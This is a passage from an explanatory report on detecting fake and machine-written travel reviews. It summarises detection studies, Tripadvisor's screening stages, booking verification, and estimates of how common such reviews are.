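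Hospitality.today's *Paraphrased fake reviews* (2025) summarises a study of this technique. Existing detectors worked reasonably well on reviews that a model had written from scratch but poorly on paraphrases. The study's own method, which looks for shared patterns of words, scored above 90% on the main measures of accuracy.

*The power of text similarity in identifying AI-LLM paraphrased documents* (Xylogiannopoulos, Xanthopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect text paraphrased by ChatGPT. The method relies on two ChatGPT paraphrases of the same text resembling each other much more than either resembles the original. The researchers had earlier tried it on Tripadvisor reviews, and in this paper they apply it to news.

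The investigator first compares the suspicious text with the original it may have copied. If the two share most of their wording, the suspicious text is clearly a copy. Otherwise, the investigator asks ChatGPT to paraphrase the original and counts the word sequences this new paraphrase shares with each of the other two texts. If the new paraphrase shares more with the suspicious text than with the original, the method classifies the suspicious text as a ChatGPT paraphrase.

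The researchers tested this on BBC articles from 2004 and 2005, using ChatGPT paraphrases as the positive cases and Google Gemini paraphrases as the negative ones. The method correctly identified 96.21% of the ChatGPT paraphrases and mistook 3.75% of the Gemini paraphrases for ChatGPT's. Because the negative cases were also machine-written, this false-positive rate does not measure how often the method would flag human rewrites. RADAR, an open-source detector of AI text that the researchers ran for comparison, classified almost all of the ChatGPT paraphrases as human-written.

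The method works only if the investigator has the original. A newspaper that suspects a copycat site usually knows which of its articles to compare, but a hotel review could be a rewording of any of thousands of reviews, perhaps from a different site and in a different language, and the investigator would have to generate a new paraphrase of each candidate. The method is less likely than most to wrongly flag an honest traveller who has a chatbot polish her own notes, because there is no earlier published review for the result to match.

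Ordinary detectors can be much less accurate on reworded text. *Explainable Deep Learning Model for ChatGPT-Rephrased Fake Review Detection Using DistilBERT* (2025) describes an experiment by Mitrović and colleagues in which a trained detector was 98% accurate on reviews written by ChatGPT, but 79% accurate on human reviews that ChatGPT had rephrased.

### A test that people and chatbots both failed

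Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, made their fake reviews harder to spot by studying how real customers write. They analysed thousands of Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and found that most were short, that more than half contained a misspelling, and that some customers wrote "LOVE" in capitals. They then prompted ChatGPT's o1 model to copy these habits, asking for about five mistakes in every ten reviews, occasional slang, uneven sentence lengths and no semicolons.

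In one study, 288 British adults each judged 25 fake reviews and 25 real Amazon reviews. They were right 50.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They judged 66% of the real reviews to be real, but also 64% of the fake ones. The more confident participants were no more accurate than the others.

The researchers then tested seven leading language models from early 2025 on the same 50 reviews, three times each. Accuracy ranged from 36% to 50%, and on average the models identified only 9% of the fakes. Grok-3 classified every review as real. The o1 model, which had generated the fakes, identified them as fake in 1 of 75 attempts.

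People and models made different mistakes. People distrusted enthusiastic reviews, so they caught more of the fakes with high ratings but also rejected more of the real ones. A fake one-star review would therefore be more likely to fool them than a fake five-star review, which could help someone trying to damage a competitor. The models tended to classify long reviews as real, whether or not they were.

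The paper's title calls fake reviews "indistinguishable to humans and machines", but the machines were general chatbots given no labelled examples, whereas Santos and Antonio's classifier had learned from more than 1,200. Meng and colleagues did not test a trained detector, which might have succeeded where the chatbots failed. The real reviews also averaged only 36 words, which gives any judge little evidence. Because the study used only 50 reviews of household goods, its exact percentages may not apply to hotels.

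The result for human readers is easier to generalise because it agrees with the other results. People scored between 53% and 62% on the Chicago reviews and 60.5% on Santos and Antonio's. Travellers who trust themselves to spot fake reviews are probably overestimating their ability.

### Why a high score may not carry over

A detector of machine-written text that scores 95% in a study can be close to useless on the next model's output. *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* (Mao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides these detectors into two families and explains why each has this weakness.

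One family of detectors, which includes Santos and Antonio's, learns from labelled examples. These detectors learn the writing patterns of the models that produced the examples, and those patterns vary between models. For instance, ChatGPT's text has markedly different readability scores from that of the older GPT-2, and a detector that OpenAI trained on GPT-2's output failed to identify text from ChatGPT. Adding variety to the training data has limited benefit. Mao and colleagues cite a detector trained on ten kinds of text from 27 models that still struggled with a new model on a new kind of text.

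The other family needs no labelled examples. These detectors use a language model to measure how predictable a text is, often through a quantity called perplexity. If the model gives the words of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, each based on the words before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

If a language model gave every word in a review a probability of 1/4, the review's perplexity would be 4, as though the writer had picked each word at random from four options. Machine-written text usually has a lower perplexity than human text because language models tend to choose words they rate as likely.

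DetectGPT, a well-known detector of this type, measures a text's perplexity before and after replacing some of its words. A consistent rise suggests that a model wrote the original. This works well when the same model wrote the text and measures its perplexity, but a platform rarely knows which model a spammer used. DetectGPT reached an AUC of 0.92 when GPT-J filled both roles, but only 0.6 when GPT-J measured text written by GPT-2, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing.

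Santos and Antonio used four tools to generate reviews, which is better than using one, but they split the reviews at random, so their classifier was trained and tested on output from the same four tools. Their 94.67% is therefore an estimate for similar reviews. They could have trained the classifier on three tools and tested it on the fourth to see how well it handles a new one. The prompts also matter. Meng and colleagues asked for slang, errors and uneven sentences, which would weaken several of the signals the classifier relies on.

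Agrahari, Kumar and Sanasam (2025), in *Can You Really Trust That Review?*, likewise object that most review datasets cover one or a few subjects and contain text from only a few models, so they built a benchmark with a wider range of subjects. Mao and colleagues instead designed a detector that looks for features that stay the same across models and subjects. It did better than existing methods on models and subjects absent from its training data, including in a case study of online reviews.

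All of these tests used language models from 2025 or earlier. Their accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well detectors would catch reviews generated with a late-2026 model, especially if the spammer adds a few real details from the hotel's page.

### Honest guests who use AI

Some honest guests use AI to polish their reviews, which is a problem for any detector of machine-written text. McGraw Hill's *Fake online reviews become more common with AI* (2025) notes that no clear test can distinguish these reviews from machine-written fakes.

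Some studies label reviews as fake simply because AI rephrased them. *Explainable Deep Learning Model for ChatGPT-Rephrased Fake Review Detection Using DistilBERT* used 1,000 Yelp restaurant reviews written by people and 1,000 human reviews rephrased by ChatGPT, and labelled all the rephrased reviews fake. Its detector was 97.25% accurate. But a diner who uses ChatGPT to tidy up a truthful review produces the same kind of text that the detector was trained to label fake. The accuracy figure therefore measures how well the detector identifies rephrasing and doesn't show how well it would find fraud.

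Santos and Antonio acknowledge that their model could flag legitimate reviews that guests have refined with AI. They suggest that platforms let reviewers disclose AI use. This might protect honest guests from having their reviews removed unfairly, but it would do little against sellers of fake reviews, who could hide their AI use or disclose it and claim to be guests with poor English.

The harm done by flagging a review as machine-written depends on the platform's rules. The Dallas Express reports that Amazon allows AI-assisted reviews if they reflect an authentic experience, while Yelp requires users to write their own. A flag is therefore only a reason to look further under Amazon's rule, but under Yelp's rule or Tripadvisor's ban it can be enough to remove a review, even if every word is true.

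Enforcement of such a ban would also be uneven. If detectors miss many rephrased reviews, as in Mitrović's experiment, two guests may polish their reviews in the same way and only one be flagged. A guest who never used AI could also be flagged. Santos and Antonio's features include contractions, sentence counts and readability, and a careful writer in a second language might use few contractions and simple, regular sentences. Their study did not test non-native writers, so the size of this risk is unknown.

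### How many of the flagged reviews are honest

Even a detector that looks for the right thing can produce mostly false alarms if fakes are rare. If 8% of 100,000 reviews are fake, the detector from the earlier example, with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, flags 7,200 fakes and 4,600 honest reviews, so 39% of the flagged reviews are honest. If only 1% are fake, it flags 900 fakes and 4,950 honest reviews, and the honest share rises to 85%.

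In general, if *π* is the share of reviews that are fake, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flagged reviews that are really fake is

*sπ* / (*sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

If fewer than about 5.3% of all reviews are fake, this detector flags more honest reviews than fake ones. The accuracy figures in most studies don't show this problem because about half the reviews in their test sets are fake. At that share, about 95% of the reviews this detector flagged would be fake.

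A platform that removes reviews automatically might require that 95% of those it removes are fake. If its detector catches 90% of fakes and 8% of all reviews are fake, the false-positive rate can be at most about 0.4%. If only 1% are fake, the limit falls to about 0.05%, or one genuine review in 2,000. Santos and Antonio's test had roughly 170 genuine reviews, so a single mistake would give a false-positive rate of 0.6%, and a test of that size can't show whether a detector is good enough for automatic removal.

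One remedy is to run the detector only on reviews that already look suspicious for reasons other than their text. Tripadvisor checks more than the wording. Foley told the Irish Examiner's *Spot the bot* that its checks cover hundreds of digital attributes of each review. Suppose such checks pick out 10,000 reviews, of which 30% are fake. If the text detector's error rates are the same in this group, it flags 2,700 fakes and 350 honest reviews, and the share of flagged reviews that are honest falls to 11%.

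## Detecting fake reviews from accounts and bookings

Every review comes with a record of which account posted it, when, from what device, and what else that account has reviewed. Tripadvisor's detection system relies less and less on a review's text and more on how someone posted it, Foley said in the interview that NBC DFW republished. These records are harder to fake than text, but they can be misleading because honest travellers sometimes behave oddly.

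### Bursts, histories, devices and groups

A burst of reviews is the simplest signal. Suppose a hotel usually receives two reviews a week. If reviews arrived independently at that rate, the chance of ten or more in one week would be about 1 in 21,500. That is rare for one hotel, but across 100,000 such hotels it would happen by chance about 240 times a year. Real guests also come in groups, for a wedding or a conference, so bursts of genuine reviews are more common than this calculation implies.

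An account's history can also help identify fake reviews. If an account reviews a spa in Hanoi, a trattoria in Lecce and a hotel in Chicago within two days, that is suspicious, because no one visits all three in that time. The reviews can still be genuine, since Tripadvisor accepts reviews for up to a year after a visit and a traveller home from a long trip may post twenty in an evening. *Detect online fake review using machine learning*, which uses 32,964 Yelp restaurant reviews from 2005 to 2024, sorts account features into three groups: structural features, such as how many friends an account has on the site; relational features, such as the compliments it has received; and activity-based features, such as how often it posts.

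Tripadvisor also considers the reviewer's IP address, device and location, according to PYMNTS. A shared IP address is weaker evidence of fake reviews than a shared phone. Guests who write reviews at the hotel use the same wifi as employees who review their own workplace, but strangers seldom share a phone.

Some patterns appear only when an investigator looks at several accounts together. If six accounts have all reviewed the same nine restaurants in four cities, coincidence is unlikely, even if each account looks ordinary alone. *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such groups try to hide. They organise in private social media groups or messaging apps that the platform can't see. Members may review the same product at different times to avoid a burst of reviews, or give a high star rating with a negative review.

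Zhang and colleagues' detector scores each account partly on the diversity and self-similarity of its network. Low diversity means that the account deals mainly with a particular set of products, and high self-similarity means that the same pattern of links keeps recurring around it. The detector's accuracy reached 89.8% on data from Amazon and 88.3% on data from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Neither test used travel reviews, but one difficulty they describe would also apply to a newly opened guesthouse. A new product has few reviews, so there is little structure to analyse, and a group of fake reviewers can quickly dominate them.

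Investigators can also compare a business's reviews across sites. *Think Outside the Dataset* presents OneReview, a system that looks for changes in a business's reputation on one review site that don't match its reputation on other sites. To fool it, a business would have to buy reviews on every site, at $10 to $25 each, and adapt them to each one. If a hotel's rating jumps on one site and stays flat on two others, the jump is worth investigating, though a promotion that attracts one site's users could also cause it.

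### Combining weak signals

None of these signals is strong enough to justify removing a review, but several together may be. One way to combine them uses odds, the chance that a review is fake divided by the chance that it is honest:

odds after = odds before × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × …

Each *r* is the number of times more common a signal is among fake reviews than among honest ones. Suppose 8% of reviews are fake, so the starting odds are 0.08/0.92, or about 0.087. A device shared with another reviewer turns up in 10% of fakes and 1% of honest reviews, which gives a ratio of 10 and raises the probability of a fake to 47%. If the review also arrived in a burst, and bursts contain 30% of fakes but 10% of honest reviews, the ratio is 3 and the probability rises to 72%. (The rates are invented.)

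The formula assumes the signals are independent among fake reviews and among honest ones, but they often aren't. Two reviews from one phone will usually share an IP address as well, so multiplying by both ratios counts nearly the same fact twice. Trained classifiers can learn such overlaps from examples. *Detect online fake review using machine learning* compares five models, of which XGBoost performed best. XGBoost builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The study estimates deception on a continuous scale instead of labelling every review real or fake. With such scores, a platform could publish low-scoring reviews, reject high-scoring ones and have its staff read the rest.

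### A graph method, step by step

A graph, in this sense, is a set of points joined by links. Zuo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Let Relations Speak*, tested a graph method on 45,954 Yelp reviews of hotels and restaurants. Each review is a point. Reviewers and businesses enter through the links, which join two reviews if they have:

- the same reviewer (49,315 links)
- the same business and the same month (573,616 links)
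- the same business and the same star rating (3,402,743 links)

The method never reads the reviews. It works as follows:

1. Each review starts as a list of numbers that describe it.
2. For each kind of link, a separate neural network averages the numbers of all the linked reviews and combines this average with the review's own numbers. It does this twice, so a review also picks up information from its neighbours' neighbours.
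3. The program converts the three results into a form that a language model can take in place of words. It inserts them into a prompt, each next to a short description of the kind of link.
4. The prompt asks whether the review is fraudulent or normal. The score is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to "fraud" minus the logarithm of the one it gives to "normal".

The second step does the work of linking. In symbols, with *x* for a review's own numbers, *m* for the average of its neighbours and *W*₁ and *W*₂ for weights learned in training,

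new value = *f*(*W*₁*x* + *W*₂*m*)

where *f* is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged. Suppose the only feature is how many reviews the account posted that day, and the weights are 0.2 and 0.5. A review from an account that posted once, surrounded by reviews from accounts that posted 8, 9 and 10 times, gets 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 4.7. An identical review among accounts that each posted once gets 0.7. The first review is suspicious only because of its neighbours.

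With all three kinds of link, the method reached an AUC of 0.921, compared with an average of 0.87 with only one. Links through the same reviewer were the most useful single kind. RGTAN, an older graph method without a language model, reached 0.919, so the graph probably accounts for most of the performance. The language model did help with sensitivity, which was 83% compared with RGTAN's 77%. A language model given the same data as text, without training for the task, did worse than guessing.

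Even with an AUC of 0.92, the method raises many false alarms. Zuo and colleagues also report a measure that combines sensitivity with the false-positive rate, and it implies that the method flagged about 17% of legitimate reviews. In this dataset, 14.5% of reviews count as fraudulent. Out of 10,000 reviews, the method would catch about 1,210 of the 1,450 fraudulent ones and flag about 1,450 legitimate ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

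*CRoC* (2025), another graph paper that uses the dataset, explains that the "fraudulent" reviews are those Yelp filtered and the legitimate ones are those it recommended. Nobody established that the filtered reviews were fake, so the AUC measures how well the method reproduces Yelp's decisions, including its mistakes. If Yelp's filter uses account history, a method based on links between reviews has an advantage over one that reads the text, whether or not the filter is right.

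Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a lot of computing power and that their graph is static, so it can't follow how a group changes its behaviour over time. *TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) adds timing. Its detector attaches a time to every link, measures the gaps between an account's posts and combines both with the text of the account's reviews. Swarup and colleagues tested it on five kinds of attack, including accounts run by language-model agents that write fluent reviews and give consistent ratings. On the agent attacks, it beat the best text-only detector by 10.9 percentage points on F1, a score that combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. This is some evidence that an agent that writes convincingly can still be detected by when and where it posts. A seller who knew how the detector worked could instruct the agent to wait longer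 between posts, but would then have fewer reviews to sell.

### Önder's study of 1.56 million Yelp users

The largest recent comparison of behaviour with text is an October 2026 study by Irem Önder, a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, covering more than 5 million Yelp reviews by about 1.56 million users. Posting patterns identified suspicious reviewers far better than review content did, according to UMass Amherst's *On Yelp, Actions Speak Louder Than Words, Study Reveals*. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a model that used only text scored 0.71 and one that used only behaviour scored 0.88. Using both raised the score only to about 0.90.

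The study flagged 5,901 accounts as anomalous, or about 0.4% of the users. This is not an estimate of how many Yelp reviewers are fake, because the number depends on where the cutoff lies and an account can be unusual for innocent reasons. The flagged accounts included about 15% of the reviewers in Yelp's Elite programme, which honours especially active members. Some of them may have been selling reviews, but a rule based on unusual activity will also tend to flag an enthusiast who reviews four restaurants every weekend, because she posts more, and about more places, than almost anyone else.

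The gap between 0.88 and 0.71 is hard to interpret without knowing independently which accounts were dishonest. Nobody can check whether 1.56 million people ate the meals they described, so researchers working at this scale have to define "anomalous" from patterns in the data. If that definition includes posting frequency, for example, a behaviour model that receives posting frequency is given part of the definition, while a text-only model has to infer it. The behaviour model would then score higher even if both were equally good at finding fraud. A better test would use accounts exposed by other means, such as a broker's client list or an undercover purchase.

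Behavioural data is also of little use for assessing people who rarely post. The users in the study wrote a little over three reviews each on average, and an account with a single review has no pattern to analyse. If an owner asked seven cousins for one review each, those reviews would be very hard to detect by analysing accounts one at a time, although links between the cousins' devices might reveal them.

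The data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so the weak result for text comes from a period when people wrote nearly all the fakes. Chatbots have probably made text less useful for detecting fakes since then. Their effect on posting patterns is harder to predict, because a program can run many accounts at a slow, ordinary pace.

### How Tripadvisor screens a review

Tripadvisor can combine signals that outside researchers never see, and it publishes more about its process than most platforms. The table shows the stages a review goes through, with the company's figures for the 31.1 million reviews it received in 2024.

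| Stage | What happens | Share of all reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic screening | Software clears the review for posting | 87.8% |
| Automatic screening | Software rejects it | 7.3% |
| Automatic screening | Software sends it to a moderator | 4.9% |
| Human moderation | Staff examine it before or after posting | 13.5%, including the 4.9% above |
| User reports | A traveller or owner disputes it | About 0.8% |
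| Undercover investigation | Staff pose as brokers to find the writers | At most about 0.4% |

Tripadvisor's software screens every review first. It looks for abnormalities such as spikes in submissions and attempts to mask an IP address, and it uses behavioural biometrics, which generally means measuring how a person types, scrolls or moves a mouse. The software also screens for insults and irrelevant content, so the 7.3% of reviews it rejected, about 2.3 million, were not all fake. Tripadvisor counted 2.7 million fake reviews that year, so at least 400,000 would have got past the software even if every review it rejected had been fake.

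Human moderators receive the reviews that the software can neither clear nor reject. They work around the clock in 28 languages and may contact the reviewer. Tripadvisor reported that they removed 40% of the reviews they examined in 2022. In 2024, moderators examined 4.2 million reviews. The software had sent them about 1.5 million of these on submission, and they examined the other 2.7 million after publication.

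User reports account for only a small part of that later work. Travellers and owners disputed 244,000 reviews in 2024, and Tripadvisor removed 28% of them, or about 68,000. It dealt with more than 80% of disputes within a day. In 2022 it removed fewer than 10% of disputed reviews for fraud, so user reports mainly help to find other violations. This makes sense, since readers can see only the text and the public profile, and owners have an obvious motive to dispute harsh reviews.

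Outsiders sometimes find large-scale fraud. In 2019 Which? told Tripadvisor it had suspicions about the hotel then ranked best in Jordan, and the company soon removed 730 of the hotel's five-star reviews. Tripadvisor said the analysis misunderstood how fake reviews work and relied on too little data. It had a point about the data, because Which? had no device records or IP addresses. But Tripadvisor's own screening had let the 730 reviews through before Which? raised its suspicions.

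Investigators who pose as brokers separately target the sellers of fake reviews. Each paid review they obtain gives the company hundreds of data points for tracing the author's earlier reviews. The company also knows for certain that these reviews are fake, and text detectors and Önder's study both lack such confirmed examples.

Its reach is limited because paid reviews are a small share of fake reviews. NBC DFW reports that they made up 4.8% of fakes in 2024, while PhocusWire gives 2.1%, or about 57,000, and attributes the 4.8% to vandalism. One of them has probably swapped the two figures. If PhocusWire is right, the number of paid reviews that Tripadvisor detected slightly more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, whereas NBC DFW's figure implies a fivefold rise.

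Tripadvisor can also act before any individual review looks suspicious. It began to scrutinise high-risk submissions from Qatar more than a month before the 2022 World Cup. When a business becomes the target of a political protest or a viral story, Tripadvisor may temporarily stop accepting reviews of it. It did this to 419 properties in 2022 and blocked 39,969 reviews, including any from real customers.

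Tripadvisor says it identified 1.3 million fake reviews in 2022 and caught 72% of them before they appeared on the site. The other 28%, roughly 360,000 reviews, were visible for some time and could affect scores and bookings. These percentages exclude any fakes the company never found, so they don't show what share of all fakes its screening stops.

### What a booking check blocks, costs and misses

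A booking-verified platform requires a reservation before it considers any of these signals. This stops fakers who have only an email address and limits how many reviews those with reservations can post.

The cost of a fake review depends on whose hotel is being reviewed. A hotel that books its own rooms loses only the commission and the use of the rooms. At €12 a booking, as in the earlier example, thirty fake reviews would cost €360 and thirty room-nights, which are nearly free in a month when the rooms would be empty anyway. Attacking a competitor costs far more because the attacker has to pay the full price of the room, and the competitor receives most of it. Thirty one-star reviews at €80 a night would cost €2,400. On Booking.com, an attacker who cancelled before check-in would save the money but couldn't leave a review. Booking verification should therefore deter attacks on rivals more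 than self-praise.

Reservations also give the platform more to investigate. Thirty bookings of one guesthouse from two payment cards would stand out, as would a guest who lives in the same building as the hotel's owner. A platform loses this advantage if it accepts any booking as proof without checking further. Tripadvisor similarly warns in its letter to the European Commission that a platform that relies too heavily on proof of purchase may become worse at detecting fraud. The company has a stake in the matter, but it also cites outside research by Nie, Zheng and Sarkar (2022) on manipulation at sites that accept reviews only from purchasers.

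A booking check misses real guests who have a reason to flatter. A guest who gets a free dinner for a five-star review has a valid reservation, and so does a receptionist's cousin who stays one night at the staff rate and names the receptionist in the review. Tripadvisor has removed reviews over staff reward schemes, but a booking check would have stopped only those written by people who never stayed. Platforms that check bookings can use some of the same remedies as open platforms, such as looking for a sudden rise in reviews that name one employee.

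Verification also gives the business some control over who can post a review. Tripadvisor says it has documented cases in which accommodation providers deleted the evidence of a stay to block a negative review. It cites only one anonymous review, of a guesthouse in Sri Lanka, so the practice may be rare, but hosts have a clear incentive. A host who persuades an unhappy guest to cancel and pay in cash keeps the room revenue, saves the commission and avoids the review.

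## How common fake and machine-written travel reviews are

Nobody knows how many travel reviews are fake, because nobody can check every trip, but three kinds of evidence give partial answers. Platforms publish how many reviews they removed. Originality.ai, which sells a detector of machine-written text, has run it on samples of reviews. Two researchers in Munich studied hotel reviews from the weeks in 2023 when Italy had no access to ChatGPT. The figures shouldn't be averaged, because the removal counts mostly cover fake reviews, while the other evidence covers machine-written ones.

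### What Tripadvisor counted in 2024

Tripadvisor received 31.1 million reviews in 2024 and counted 2.7 million of them, or 8.7%, as fake. NBC DFW reports a share of about 8%, which is what you get if the 31.1 million excludes the fakes. The other columns of this table are calculated from PhocusWire's split by category.

| Category | Share of fakes | Approximate number | Per 1,000 reviews submitted |
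|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting | 54% | 1,460,000 | 47 |
| Member fraud | 39% | 1,050,000 | 34 |
| Vandalism | 4.8% | 130,000 | 4 |
| Paid reviews | 2.1% | 57,000 | 2 |

NBC DFW swaps the figures for vandalism and paid reviews. With either set of figures, boosting and paid reviews, which are nearly always positive, together outnumber vandalism by more than eleven to one. Member fraud can be positive or negative, since a user acting alone may invent a good dinner or a bad one.

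The 2.7 million figure excludes fakes that Tripadvisor missed and includes any honest reviews it removed by mistake. If it made no such mistakes, the number of fakes it missed depends on the share it caught, which is unknown. The table shows the number missed under three guesses at that share.

| Assumed sensitivity | Fakes submitted | Share of all submissions | Fakes left on the site | Share of the reviews left |
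|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.0 million | 10% | 0.3 million | 1% |
| 75% | 3.6 million | 12% | 0.9 million | 3% |
| 50% | 5.4 million | 17% | 2.7 million | 10% |

The last column matters most to a traveller, but Tripadvisor's figures are least informative about it, because a company could publish the same total whether it caught nearly all fake reviews or only half. Foley told CNBC that Tripadvisor will never be perfect but catches fakes eventually. If so, fakes make up a smaller share of older reviews than of recent ones, which is a problem because recent reviews help a hotel's ranking.

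Tripadvisor also removed 214,000 reviews in 2024 that it believed AI had written, about 0.7% of submissions. According to Tourism Update's *AI reviews fuel distrust in travel platforms*, they covered 101,411 properties in 189 countries, an average of about two per property. This low average fits Foley's view that most of the reviews come from ordinary guests polishing their prose, but only weakly supports it. A few hotels could still have hundreds each, and a careful broker would also spread its work across many clients.

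### Why more detections need not mean more fakes

Tripadvisor counted 1.3 million fakes in 2022, 2 million in 2023 and 2.7 million in 2024. With *N* for the number of reviews submitted, *π* for the share that are fake, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false-positive rate, the number of detections is

detections = *N* × (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Any of the four quantities can raise the total. Submissions explain little of the rise, because they grew only from about 30 million to 31.1 million. Higher sensitivity, meaning that Tripadvisor caught a larger share of fakes, could explain all of it. Suppose 9% of reviews were fake in both 2022 and 2024, and Tripadvisor never flagged an honest one. The whole increase would then occur if Tripadvisor went from catching 48% of fakes to catching 96%. If 15% were fake in both years, going from 29% to 58% would do the same. Foley said better detection was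 the main reason for the rise and that the number of fakes on the site had not doubled.

A change in what counts as fake has a similar effect. In 2023 Tripadvisor concentrated on incentivised reviews, which made up 22% of those it blocked, according to PhocusWire's *Tripadvisor blocks record 2 million fake reviews in 2023* (2024). That is about 440,000 reviews. The number of blocked reviews rose by 700,000 that year, so the stricter approach accounts for at most 63% of the increase, or less if the 2022 figure already included some incentivised reviews. An honest review written in return for a free cookie may have been accepted as genuine in 2022 but counted as fake in 2023.

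PhocusWire reports that Tripadvisor's 2025 transparency report cited a 34% fall in attempts to post fake reviews from the previous year, although detections rose by about a third. Both can be true if "attempts" means something narrower than all fake reviews, or if many of the reviews removed in 2024 dated from earlier years. Without a definition of "attempts", the 34% fall is no better a guide to the trend than the rise in detections.

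The number of reviews a platform removes can depend heavily on how many it receives. Google Maps blocked or removed 55 million reviews in 2020, 20 million fewer than in 2019. In *A look at how we tackle fake and fraudulent contributed content*, Google attributes the drop to people going out less during the pandemic and so writing fewer reviews.

### Counts from Google, Yelp, Airbnb and Booking.com

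Other large platforms publish newer figures, but these answer slightly different questions.

Google blocked or removed more than 240 million reviews in 2024, according to Google's *New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy*. In 2025, it blocked or removed more than 292 million and published just over a billion, according to Samantaray (2026) in *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps*. Those figures imply that Google rejected more than a fifth of submitted reviews, well over twice Tripadvisor's share. But Google's total covers every breach of its policies, including insults and off-topic rants, and every kind of business, from hotels to dentists, so the share of hotel reviews that are fake could be much lower or, in principle, higher.

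Yelp received about 22 million reviews in 2025 and filtered out nearly 500,000 that looked AI-generated, or about 2.3%. That is more than three times Tripadvisor's 0.7% for 2024. The difference could come from growing use of chatbots, Yelp's new detection tools, or its coverage of businesses outside travel, such as locksmiths and plumbers. Removals also depend on each site's policies. Trustpilot, another large review site, allows AI-assisted reviews of genuine experiences, according to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*, so a low count of AI removals there would be little evidence that its users write few such reviews.

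The share of reviews that Yelp's staff removed rose from 3% in 2024 to 11% in 2025, and airline scams may explain most of the increase. Yelp removed more than 889,800 accounts in 2025 that posed as airline phone support, and when it closes an account for deceptive behaviour, it also deletes that account's reviews. The increase amounts to roughly 1.8 million reviews, so two posts from each of those accounts would account for it. Such posts defraud travellers, but they are probably meant to get people to call a false number, and they have little to do with an airline's star rating.

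User reports are less alarming. In the United States, Yelp removed 185,100 reviews in 2024 and 193,700 in 2025 after consumers or businesses reported them. About 48,000 of those removed each year did not describe a first-hand experience (26% in 2024 and 25% in 2025). This number could also have stayed steady because readers, who are poor at spotting fakes, missed the new ones that Yelp's software was built to find.

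Airbnb does not report moderated reviews separately. Its report under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to publish moderation data, covers 17 February to 31 December 2024 and lists 48,372 restrictions in a category that combines moderated reviews with other content that broke its terms of service (Airbnb, 2025). A separate category for "inauthentic content" had 6,776 restrictions and 13,499 suspensions, but the company's notes on appeals suggest that fake listings account for many of these. Removal totals also include mistakes, since Airbnb reversed 2,338 of the 5,668 decisions that users appealed (41%). The error rate across all its decisions is probably much lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

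Booking.com prepares a report under the same law. According to the company's *Digital Services Act* page, the report covers the volume and nature of all content removed from the site. These counts would be more useful if they listed reviews separately, because a platform that verifies bookings could also report how many of the removed reviews were linked to a real reservation.

### What Originality.ai's detector flagged

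A detector survey can cover reviews that a platform has left online, which removal counts cannot. Madeleine Lambert, Originality.ai's director of marketing and sales, reports one such survey in *Fake AI TripAdvisor Reviews Increased by 137% from 2019 to 2024*. The company collected 10,000 Tripadvisor reviews of hotels, restaurants, attractions and other places in 20 large North American cities, then ran its detector on them. It flagged these shares:

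| Year of the review | Share flagged as probably AI-written |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.49% |
| 2022 | 5.57% |
| 2023 | 4.68% |
| 2024 | 10.7% |

The 2019 figure is the most informative because ChatGPT was not released until 30 November 2022. Text generators existed in 2019, but they were clumsy and few people outside research used them, so nearly all the reviews flagged for that year must be false positives. This also undermines the "137%" in the title, since the growth rate is measured from a baseline made up almost entirely of the detector's errors.

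Fortunately, a detector with a known false-positive rate can still give a usable estimate. Let *t* be the true share of synthetic reviews. The detector flags a share *s* of those, and a share *f* of the human-written rest:

flagged share = *st* + *f*(1 − *t*)

Rearranging gives

*t* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

If the false-positive rate is 4.49% and the sensitivity is 90%, the true share for 2024 is (10.7 − 4.49) / (90 − 4.49), or about 7.3%. For 2023, it is 0.19 / 85.51, or about 0.2%.

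The same calculation gives 1.3% for 2022, which is too high, most likely by chance, since ChatGPT was available only in December that year. If the 10,000 reviews were spread evenly over six years, each year would have about 1,670, and a flagged share of 5% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus one percentage point. The shares for 2019, 2022 and 2023 are then all consistent with a constant false-positive rate of around 5% and almost no synthetic reviews, but the jump in 2024 is far too large to be due to chance alone.

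Its exact size depends on the assumptions. This table shows the corrected share for 2024 with the false-positive rate from either 2019 or 2022.

| Assumed sensitivity | False-positive rate 4.49% | False-positive rate 5.57% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.3% | 6.1% |
| 70% | 9.5% | 8.0% |
| 50% | 13.6% | 11.5% |

A sensitivity of 50% is plausible. Detectors miss many reviews that a chatbot has only reworded, and if Foley is right, most guests who use chatbots use them for rewording.

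If the 7.3% rate applied to all of Tripadvisor, about 2 million synthetic reviews from 2024 would have remained on the site, and the 214,000 that the company removed would be less than a tenth of all synthetic reviews from that year. This is possible, since Tripadvisor has good reason to delete only the clearest cases, but the sample is not representative enough to establish it. The survey covered big cities on one continent and used whichever reviews Tripadvisor's data service returned, up to five at a time, until it had 10,000. A random sample of the site would include more small towns and more guests writing in languages other than English.

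### Longer reviews, higher figures

In Originality.ai's other travel survey, *1 in 5 Luxury Hotel Reviews Are AI-Generated in 2025* (2025), Lambert reports that the detector flagged more than 20% of the 2025 reviews as AI-generated. The sample had 3,947 Google Maps reviews of 100 four- and five-star hotels, ten in each of ten US cities. All the reviews were from 2020 onwards and at least 100 words long.

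The word limit probably raises the result. A guest who types "Great pool, slow lift" has no need of a chatbot, while one who asks a chatbot for help tends to get several paragraphs. Suppose a quarter of all reviews have 100 words or more, and that 20% of those are synthetic but only 2% of the shorter ones are. The overall share would be 6.5%, less than a third of the headline figure. (The quarter and the 2% are invented.)

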